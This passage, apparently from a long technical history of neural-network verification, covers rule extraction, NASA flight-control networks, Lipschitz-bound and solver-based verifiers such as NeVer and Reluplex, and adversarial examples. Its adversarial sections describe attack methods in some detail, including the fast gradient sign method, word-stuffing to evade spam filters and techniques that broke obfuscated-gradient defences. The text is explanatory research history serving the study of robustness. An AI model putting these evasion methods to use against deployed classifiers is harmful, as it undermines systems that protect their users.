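where α2 and α3 are two of the joint angles. It covered 17.1% of all joint positions. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough for more than half of the space, which doesn't match his table.) Near the boundary between safe and unsafe the boxes had to be very small, and since the boundary is curved, no finite number of boxes fills the space completely.

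Thrun's method proved that every rule held for the network. Whether a rule also held for the arm depended on how accurately the network had learned the arm's geometry, which Thrun could measure only on examples. He doubted that compact rules would suit complex networks, remarking that "Neural networks are their own best description". His interval method has outlasted the rule extraction, and researchers later used interval bounds in training as well.

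### Networks in aircraft

NASA wanted to use neural networks in flight emergencies. Over about 30 years, at least ten aircraft had suffered major failures of their flight controls, and more than 1,100 people had died. NASA developed the Intelligent Flight Control System with Boeing and two research partners to keep a damaged aircraft flyable by working out how its responses had changed. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes how NASA planned to check the system before test flights on a modified F-15 fighter.

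The system combined two networks. One learned from wind tunnel data before the flight and then kept its weights fixed. It estimated how the aircraft reacts to its controls, such as how strongly the rudder turns it. The other network kept learning during the flight and corrected these estimates when they didn't match the sensor data. A conventional controller then used the corrected estimates to calculate commands.

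The sample requirements for the fixed network allow a maximum error of 15% of each output's range and an average error of 5%. Engineers were to check these limits on test data that lay between the training points. They were also to disturb all eight inputs at two flight conditions, for example by shifting the angle of attack by up to 2° in steps of 0.25°, and check that the aircraft still handled acceptably. The rule of thumb for the size of the training set was 100 examples per weight for a 1% error. None of this proves anything about the inputs between the test points. In an appendix to the report, the NASA computer scientist Johann Schumann writes that there were no standard methods for verifying even networks with fixed weights. He proposes measuring the slope of the network's output at many points to judge how far from each point the test result still applies, but this assumes that the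 function has no abrupt changes.

Limits in the surrounding software gave firmer protection. If the aircraft flew faster than Mach 1.6, the software passed 1.6 to the network, so the network never received a speed outside its training range. Mackall and colleagues describe the same technique, called clipping, for outputs. In the example network, clipping would replace y with 2.5 whenever y was larger. The property would then hold for any weights, although the clipped value could still be wrong.

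The network that learned in flight was harder to verify because a proof about one set of weights does not apply to the next. NASA's engineers planned to use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing at every step. Turing had used a decreasing number in much the same way to prove that his factorial program stops. Such a proof can show that learning settles down, but not that the result is accurate. Mackall and colleagues focus on the fixed network and leave the verification of learning networks to research that was still under way.

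Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aerospace supplier Goodrich, worked on measuring how much fuel is in an aircraft's tanks. The amount is calculated from the tilt of the aircraft and the height of the fuel, usually with a large look-up table, which a small network could replace. In the patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argues that networks have a reputation for unpredictability because of training, and that certifying a trained network should be no harder than certifying a table. The application dates from 16 December 1999, according to the European version of the patent, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003). Zakrzewski presented the method to researchers in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001).

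His method turns a grid of tests into a proof. It needs a Lipschitz constant, a number K that limits how fast the function f can change:

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K × (distance between v and z)

For a network with one hidden layer, the weights and the steepest slope of the activation function give an upper bound K on how fast the output can change with the input. If every possible input lies within a distance r of some test point, the output can't exceed the largest test result by more than K × r.

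For the example network, K = 2. On a grid with steps of 0.25, no point of the square is farther than 0.177 from a grid point. The largest value on the grid is 2, so y cannot exceed 2 + 2 × 0.177 = 2.354, and 81 evaluations are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. The altered network with the spike passed 40,401 tests in the first section, but this method would not prove y ≤ 2.5 for it. The spike rises with a slope of 5,000, so K is at least about 5,000. Even with grid steps of 0.01, the method cannot rule out an output between test points that is 35 higher than the outputs at them.

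Zakrzewski applied the same reasoning to the difference between the network and the table. He compared the values and slopes of the two functions at the corners of each grid cell and calculated the largest possible error inside the cell. If the bounds were too wide, the engineer could refine the grid and repeat the procedure. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the method to networks that estimate a quantity from sensor signals, which also required limits on the noise. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) applied a related technique to networks built from polynomials.

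A grid is practical only for a few inputs. With 100 values for each input, three inputs need a million evaluations and five need ten billion. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the table or simulation used as the reference. Zakrzewski proved that the network stayed close to this reference, and stated that if the simulation of the fuel tank was wrong, the network would be wrong too. The simulation still had to be tested against a real tank.

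### Pulina and Tacchella's verifier

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa presented NeVer (Neural networks Verifier) at the conference Computer Aided Verification. Both came from automated reasoning, the field that builds programs for solving logical formulas. Their paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, defines a network as safe if its output stays between two limits for every input in a given box. The example property y ≤ 2.5 has this form, with only an upper limit.

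NeVer hands the search for a counterexample to HySAT, a solver that decides whether any numbers satisfy a combination of logical conditions and arithmetic constraints. The obstacle is the sigmoid. It contains an exponential function, and mathematicians don't know whether any algorithm can decide every formula that combines such functions with ordinary arithmetic. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the curve with a staircase of boxes. They divided the horizontal axis into steps of width p. Since the slope is never more than 1/4, the sigmoid rises by at most p/4 within a step:

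if kp ≤ z ≤ (k + 1)p, then σ(kp) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(kp) + p/4

With p = 0.5, for instance, any z between 0 and 0.5 gets the output range 0.5 to 0.625, which contains the true curve's values of 0.5 to 0.622. A single box is enough at each end, where the curve is almost flat. The staircase network is an over-approximation, so if it is safe, the real network is safe too.

NeVer then repeats the following steps:

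1. Build the staircase network with step width p.
2. Ask HySAT for inputs that could push the output beyond the limits. If there are none, report "safe".
3. Otherwise, take the midpoint of the box of inputs that HySAT found and run the real network on it. If the output breaks the limits, report "unsafe".
4. If it doesn't, the alarm was false. Divide p by 1.1 and start again.

The example network shows how a false alarm arises. Suppose we replace its ReLUs with steps of width 0.5. At the input (1, 0) both hidden sums are 1, which falls into the step from 1 to 1.5, so the staircase allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 and y = 3, while the real network gives 2. If we halve the steps to 0.25, each hidden neuron can be at most 0.25 too high, so y is at most 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the property holds.

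Abstraction refinement was already an established technique for checking circuits and programs. It usually uses each false counterexample to find where the approximation needs more detail. Pulina and Tacchella instead narrowed every step of the approximation whenever a false counterexample appeared, so they called their version counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided. They also described the algorithm as complete, but it never terminates if the network's largest output exactly equals the limit, because the staircase approximation always overshoots slightly and keeps producing false counterexamples.

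They tested NeVer on an industrial robot arm, the PUMA 500. The network received the angles of six joints and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It had three hidden neurons, which makes 25 weights and biases in total. The 141 training examples all lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and a prediction outside that range counted as unsafe. The typical error (the root mean square) on examples left out of training was 2.4 centimetres. By the usual standards of machine learning, this was a very good network. NeVer gave these results:

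| Permitted output (metres) | Result | Rounds | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.350 to 0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| −0.450 to 0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| −0.550 to 0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| −0.575 to 0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| −0.600 to 0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.650 to 0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

For some joint angles, the network placed the tip more than 0.55 metres from the centre, at least 20 centimetres beyond the permitted range, which was not apparent from the average error. The tightest range that NeVer could prove was 64% wider than the intended one, and Pulina and Tacchella themselves judged it too wide for practical use.

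Pulina and Tacchella also tried to repair the network with its false alarms. A false alarm marks an input whose output would break the limit if the network were slightly less precise. They took one such input, used a simulator of the arm to compute the correct position, added the pair to the training data and trained again. NeVer could then prove a range of ±0.4 metres. For ten comparison networks, each trained with one random extra example, the proven ranges were between ±0.47 and ±0.6. A second extra example brought the repaired network's range to ±0.355, very close to the goal. An automatic version used the old network's output instead of the simulator's as the correct answer, and the proven range was ±0.45. These were small experiments on one robot arm, and they had no theory to explain the results. They warned that retraining with an extra example can also destroy a guarantee already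 proved.

HySAT's running time rose steeply as the steps got smaller. For the easy range of ±0.65 metres, it took 0.13 seconds with steps of 0.5, about 30 seconds with steps of 0.05, and 96,116 seconds (nearly 27 hours) with steps of 0.005. The formula for the smallest steps had 443,400 clauses, though the network had only three hidden neurons.

In 2012, Pulina and Tacchella followed with a study of SMT solvers, the family of programs that includes HySAT. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), the new properties in this study included local ones, which concern only a region of the inputs, and bounds on how strongly the output reacts to a change in the input. The networks were still small, with tens of activation functions at most. Karsten Scheibler and colleagues used a solver for nonlinear arithmetic in 2015 and met essentially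 the same limits. In five years, the approach had advanced from three hidden neurons to tens, while image classifiers already had millions of weights.

### Was the 2010 paper the first?

Pulina and Tacchella wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had investigated formal verification of this kind of machine learning before. They cited neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski. Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, later credited Zakrzewski's 2001 paper with the first analytical approach to verifying a network's accuracy, but wrote that it "did not consider algorithmic verification".

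This distinction is hard to maintain. Zakrzewski's patent has flowcharts for a computer program that calculates guaranteed bounds in finitely many steps, with the user refining the grid if the bounds are too loose. Thrun has an even stronger claim to the first automatic verifier. His 1993 program took a trained network and a rule, assumed the rule was false, and searched automatically for a contradiction. If a verifier is a program that can prove a property of a network for every input in a range, Thrun had one 17 years before NeVer.

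NeVer, the tool from the 2010 paper, can fairly be called the first automatic verifier only in a narrow sense. It has a good claim to be the first to translate a trained network and a safety property into a formula for a general-purpose solver, and to use false alarms to refine the translation. Most of the verifiers that Leofante and colleagues survey also turn networks into constraints for a solver, so that line of research naturally starts with NeVer.

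For several years, few researchers followed Pulina and Tacchella. Leofante and colleagues list 17 papers that prove properties of networks with such solvers. Only four appeared between 2010 and 2016, including two by Pulina and Tacchella, while 11 appeared in 2017. In a 2016 search of the software verification literature described on decomposition.al, the first relevant result was still the 2010 paper.

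The poor scaling is part of the explanation, and it came largely from the sigmoid. Each sigmoid had to be approximated by a staircase function, and finer steps made the formula much larger. Two linear cases describe a ReLU exactly, so it needs no such approximation, but ReLUs became common in large networks only after 2010.

There was also little demand for verification. Industry mostly kept neural networks out of systems with strict safety requirements, so few engineers needed proofs, and the lack of proofs gave regulators a reason to keep networks out. Many machine learning researchers had moved to other models. Those who returned to neural networks judged them by average accuracy, while solver developers worked mainly on circuits and programs. Leofante and colleagues, who call the two communities "separated at birth", attribute the revival of interest to the discovery that image classifiers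 with excellent test results could fail after tiny changes to a picture.

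## The adversarial-examples paper of 2013

In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet got by far the best score in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Within about a year, companies were using deep networks to recognise speech and search photo collections.

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how to make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

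### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and his co-authors treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Take an image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l. The task is to find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖₂ = √(r_1² + … + r_m²) is the length of r. Solving this exactly is hard, so they turned the first condition into a penalty:

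minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is the error that training normally reduces, calculated here as if l were the right answer. A large c favours small changes and a small c favours fooling the network, so the program tries different values of c. Backpropagation calculates the slopes, as it does in training, but the program changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The program finds a change that fools the network, but a smaller one may exist.

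Szegedy and his colleagues attacked AlexNet, a separate network with about a billion weights trained on images from YouTube, and several small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. They measured the size of each alteration by the root mean square of the changes to the pixels. The average was 0.0065 for 64 photographs altered to fool AlexNet, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white, and between 0.058 and 0.14 for the MNIST networks.

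Random changes were far less harmful. A network still classified 51% of digits correctly when random noise was so strong that people could hardly read them. It classified none of the adversarial examples correctly, although their changes were more than ten times smaller. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that adversarial images are sparse among the neighbours of an image, so random sampling rarely finds one.

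Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether an example made for one network fools another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. These were the error rates:

| Change to the digits | Size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
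| made to fool A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| the same, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes rarely fooled C. When enlarged, they fooled it on 43% of the digits, although A and C shared no training images. The weakness therefore could not be an accident of one network or one training set. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare but close to every point.

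### A bound for each layer

A short section near the end of the paper has attracted much less attention than the attack. In it, Szegedy and colleagues calculated a Lipschitz constant for each layer separately. Zakrzewski had used the same kind of limit for networks with one hidden layer. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so a layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The product of the layers' constants is a valid limit for the whole network.

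For AlexNet's eight layers of weights, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 793,000. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 10 points. To close that gap, the list of scores must move by at least 10/√2, or about 7.1. The bound therefore guarantees that no change with a length below 7.1/793,000, or about 0.000009, can alter the decision. But the smallest possible change to a digital photograph, one step in one colour of one pixel, has a length of about 0.004, so the guarantee covers only the original picture.

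Multiplying the layers' bounds gives such a poor result because it treats every layer as if it received its worst possible input. For example, one layer might double its first input and halve its second, and the next might do the opposite. Each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 2, so ten such pairs have a combined bound of 2^20, or about a million, even though together they return any positive input unchanged.

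In the example network, each of the two layers has a bound of √2. Their product, 2, happens to be exact, since y = 2·x1 wherever both hidden neurons are on. But applying the bound once does not prove y ≤ 2.5. At the centre of the square y is 0, and the corners are √2 away, so the upper limit is 2√2, or about 2.83. Zakrzewski solved this with a grid of test points, but a grid over hundreds of pixels is impossible.

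Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that such examples exist. They proposed penalising large bounds during training.

### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on such attacks to the study of spam filters in 2004. They describe the idea that it began with image classifiers as a misconception.

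*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a spam filter that scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. A spammer who knows the scores can add the most innocent-looking words until the total drops below the threshold. The paper framed this as a search for the smallest set of changes that gets an email past the filter. Szegedy and colleagues later posed the same problem for images, measuring the size of the change by ‖r‖₂ instead of the number of words.

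The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails in their test collection. After the simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each email, the filter missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that checks whether a spammer could have produced an email by disguising a typical spam message, and this filter missed only 93. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached a stable state. Words that helped the spammer in one round became suspicious in the next and useful again in the one after.

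*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in September 2013, describes an attack on support vector machines and small neural networks. The attack changes an input in small steps, following the slope of the classifier's score downhill, and stops at a maximum distance from the original. It made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7. It also disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords that are common in harmless ones, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the classifier could train a copy on only 100 files and do nearly as well.

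The neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues found that the score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the attack could not use the slope to choose how to change them. They added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, and the attack worked far better. Several later defences of image classifiers also appeared strong because their slopes were of little use to attackers.

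The 2013 image results were still a surprise. Spammers and malware authors had always tried to get past filters, but anyone who looked could see their changes. Szegedy and colleagues fooled some of the best image classifiers of the time with pictures that looked unaltered.

### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the comparison with rational numbers. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny effects add up.

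Take a linear classifier for images with 784 pixels. Every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, a positive total means "7" and a negative total means "3". Suppose that a picture of a 7 has a total of 2. Changing one pixel by 0.06 moves the total by only 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. But if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.06, always in the direction that lowers the total, the effect is

784 × 0.003 = 2.352

The new total is −0.352, and the classifier labels the picture a 3. If the pixels change in random directions instead, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by only √784 × 0.003 = 0.084. The targeted change moves the total 28 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

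For a deep network, the attacker replaces the weights with the slopes of the loss J at the image:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x))

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. It needs one pass of backpropagation, whereas the 2013 attack had to solve a long optimisation problem for each image. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate on MNIST to 99.9% for a linear classifier and to 89.4% for a deep network. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white. With ε = 0.007, the method made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon.

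The explanation also accounts for transfer. If networks trained for the same task end up with similar slopes, the same change should fool them all. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier the adversarial examples they had made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the researchers calculated exactly where it switches between them on the way from an image to its adversarial version. The two images lay on different pieces, and there were more switches in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The researchers concluded that the explanation's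 basic assumption was false. Their result rules out a network that is strictly linear around each image, but not one that is roughly linear, because the slope may change little from piece to piece.

### Defences that kept failing

The fast attack made it practical to include adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new ones as the deep network trained, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

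Other researchers proposed dozens more defences, such as cleaning up the image before classification or adding randomness to the network. Most of them tested a defence by attacking it, and concluded that it worked if the attacks failed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used stronger attacks to show that one prominent defence, defensive distillation, had limited value.

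Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on hiding the slopes that attacks follow, which protects a network much less than removing the adversarial examples would. Suppose the example network raises an alarm when y is greater than 1. At the point (−0.1, 0), both hidden neurons are off, y is 0, and small steps in any direction leave it at 0, so an attack that follows the slope has no direction to move in. But an adversarial example still exists, because moving each input by 0.6, to (0.5, 0.6), gives y = 1.1 and raises the alarm.

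Athalye and his co-authors found a way around each kind of hidden slope:

- If the defence first passes the image through a cleaning step with no usable slope, the attacker runs that step normally but calculates the slopes as if it had left the image unchanged.
- If the defence is random, the attacker averages the slopes over many random draws.
- If the defence repeats a calculation so often that the slopes vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the repetition.

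They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The six classified between 0% and 9% of the attacked images correctly, and the seventh 55%. The two defences that did not hide their slopes both used adversarial training. The better of them, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Madry's team chose the weights θ to solve

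minimise over θ the average of [ the largest loss for any change of at most ε per pixel ]

They estimated the largest loss by taking many small steps along the slope and moving back inside the limit whenever a step crossed it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that this paper and two earlier ones had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works to break a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Only a proof can show this, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their count because these came with claims of provable security.

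### A property that needs no expert

The attacks also gave verification researchers a property to prove. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a classifier should give the same answer for x and x + r if every pixel changes by less than ε, where ε is too small for a sensor to register. This property is local robustness, given as a formula in the first section.

Writing a local robustness property does not require a specialist in aircraft or robot arms. The images in a test set are already labelled, so each image and a choice of ε make a complete property. MNIST's 10,000 test images give 10,000 properties for each ε.

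Szegedy and colleagues posed the closely related problem of finding the smallest change to an image that alters a network's decision. If d is the size of that change, the network is locally robust at that image exactly when d is greater than ε. A successful attack shows that d is at most the size of the change it found, while a verifier proves a lower bound on d.

In the example network with its alarm at 1, the point (0.4, 0.1) gives y = 0.8. An attack might find the point (0.55, 0.1), where y = 1.1, so d is at most 0.15. If each input moves by at most 0.05, y cannot exceed 0.9, so d is greater than 0.05. The exact value of d is 0.1, since y reaches 1 when x1 reaches 0.5. For a large image classifier, the gap between the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from verifiers may be wide, and the layer bounds of 2013 barely narrowed it.

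### Whether small pixel changes matter

Gilmer and colleagues objected that hardly any real attacker is limited to tiny changes. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers don't mind. Researchers often cited an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Such an attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

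The limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence by Madry's team, which nobody had broken for pixel changes of up to 0.3. When they allowed any change to the background around a digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at random also fooled it, typically after six tries. Many defences also increase the number of errors on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits one picture after another until the network makes a mistake.

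Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method produces errors so predictably that an attacker can rely on them, even though they make up a negligible share of all possible images. Whether a defence is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended network was the better choice if attackers accounted for at least 7.1% of cases. Goodfellow also defended work on small changes as basic research into how networks fail. He and his co-authors had intended the problem as a toy version whose solution would carry over to realistic attacks, but the 2018 paper concedes that this had not happened.

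The objection limits the value of a proof more than it discredits local robustness as a property to verify. Most realistic sets of changes include the tiny ones, so a network that fails the small test would fail a broader one too. But a proof that no pixel change below 0.01 can fool a network gives no assurance about stickers, cropping or a sign lying on the ground. A verifier can in principle handle other changes, but this again requires an expert to describe them in the input condition φ. Local robustness became popular because it was easy to state and score, which is a better reason to use it for comparing verifiers than to trust a network proved to have it.

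### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found that the published results were too high, often by more than ten percentage points. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes AutoAttack as the most reliable test.

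In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the most robust model classifies 75.28% of the attacked images correctly, up from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 with almost the same limit. The same model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, while the best undefended model gets 99.5%. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024.

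Harder tasks have lower scores. The 30 defended models for ImageNet average 46.69% under attack, even though the limit is only 4/255, and the 38 models for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, average 32.12% with a limit of 8/255. Networks trained to resist attacks also lose accuracy when larger changes are allowed. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from about 47% at 8/255 to 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

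All of these figures are upper limits, because they include every image for which AutoAttack found no counterexample, and a stronger attack could find some. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier has proved that no counterexample exists, cannot be higher than these figures.

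## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 2017

Early in 2017, five researchers at Stanford University released a verifier for ReLU networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, whereas Pulina and Tacchella had verified networks with about 20 hidden neurons. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill came from formal verification. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer had helped design the networks, which were part of a prototype system for steering drones away from other aircraft.

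### ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor called ACAS X, which includes a version for drones called ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3° per second.

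The designers calculated a score for each advisory in a very large number of situations and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones that together need less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks did as well as the table in simulations, and using several small networks made them about as fast as the table.

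Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the bearing, which is the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their safe separation in height
- the previous advisory

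The last two quantities determine which network the system uses. The designers chose nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and there are five possible previous advisories, which makes 45 combinations. The other five are the network's inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and gives one score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that this was not enough to rule out errors in the networks.

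They wrote ten properties. The third says that a drone must not receive "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming straight at it. The input condition is

1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800

−0.06 ≤ bearing ≤ 0.06

intruder's heading ≥ 3.10

drone's speed ≥ 980

intruder's speed ≥ 960

with the angles in radians. A heading of 3.10 is about 178°, so the aircraft are flying in almost opposite directions, and at these speeds they would meet in less than a second. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A counterexample must therefore meet the five lines above and four more:

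clear ≤ weak left, clear ≤ weak right, clear ≤ strong left, clear ≤ strong right

where each name stands for that advisory's score. All nine lines are linear inequalities, so the ReLUs are the only part of the problem that is not linear.

### From simplex to Reluplex

The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, is a standard way to solve linear programs. Every variable has a lower and an upper limit, and equations connect the variables. Simplex treats some variables as free and calculates the others from them. It starts with every variable at zero, which satisfies the equations but may break some limits. If a free variable is outside its limits, simplex moves it back. If a calculated variable is outside its limits, simplex swaps its role with that of a free variable that has room to move in the right direction, a step called a pivot, and then corrects it. If there is no such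 free variable, the problem has no solution.

Katz and colleagues represented each ReLU by two variables, b for the weighted sum that goes in and f for the value that comes out. Simplex can handle everything except the rule f = max(0, b). Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", lets b and f disagree for a while and corrects them later:

1. Use simplex to bring every variable within its limits. If this is impossible, the current case contains no counterexample.
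2. Look for a ReLU where f differs from max(0, b). If there is none, the current values are a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, repair that ReLU by changing either f or b to match the other, and return to step 1.
4. If the same ReLU has already needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases. In one, b is at least 0 and f equals b. In the other, b is at most 0 and f is 0.

The property holds if every case turns out to be impossible.

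The example network has the equations b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2 and y = f1 + f2. Suppose we ask Reluplex whether y can reach 1.5. One possible run goes like this:

| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| raise f1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | f1 does not match b1 |
| raise b1 by raising x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
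| lower x1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | f2 does not match b2 |
| raise f2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | none |

The run ends at the point (1, 0.5), where the real network also gives y = 2. The run needed two ReLU repairs and no splits.

### Four cases and 2^300 cases

To prove an upper limit on y, we can go through every combination of on and off. Within each one, the network is linear:

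| h1 | h2 | y equals | Largest y | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

So y never exceeds 2, and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. The method gives the exact maximum, whereas the interval arithmetic of the 1990s gave an upper limit of 4.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and up to 2^300 combinations of on and off states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for any computer to check. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by repeatedly tightening the limits on the variables, which can show that a ReLU must be on or must be off.

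In the example, this makes splitting unnecessary. We assume y is at least 2.5. Neither b1 nor b2 can exceed 2, so f1 and f2 can't either. For their sum to reach 2.5, each must be at least 0.5, which means both ReLUs are on. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, contradicting the assumption. Thrun's program could have made the same start in 1993, but it treated the layers separately and needed three passes. Reluplex keeps all the equations together, so x2 cancels out immediately.

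On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the limits enough to settle all the others. They also borrowed a backtracking technique from logic solvers. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once instead of exploring their other branches.

Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots it measured the accumulated rounding error, and it rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks did not guarantee soundness.

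### What Reluplex proved

The researchers first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each problem. The logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three in a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. For every problem, some input met the conditions, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that no such input exists.

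The ten properties included both kinds of answer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
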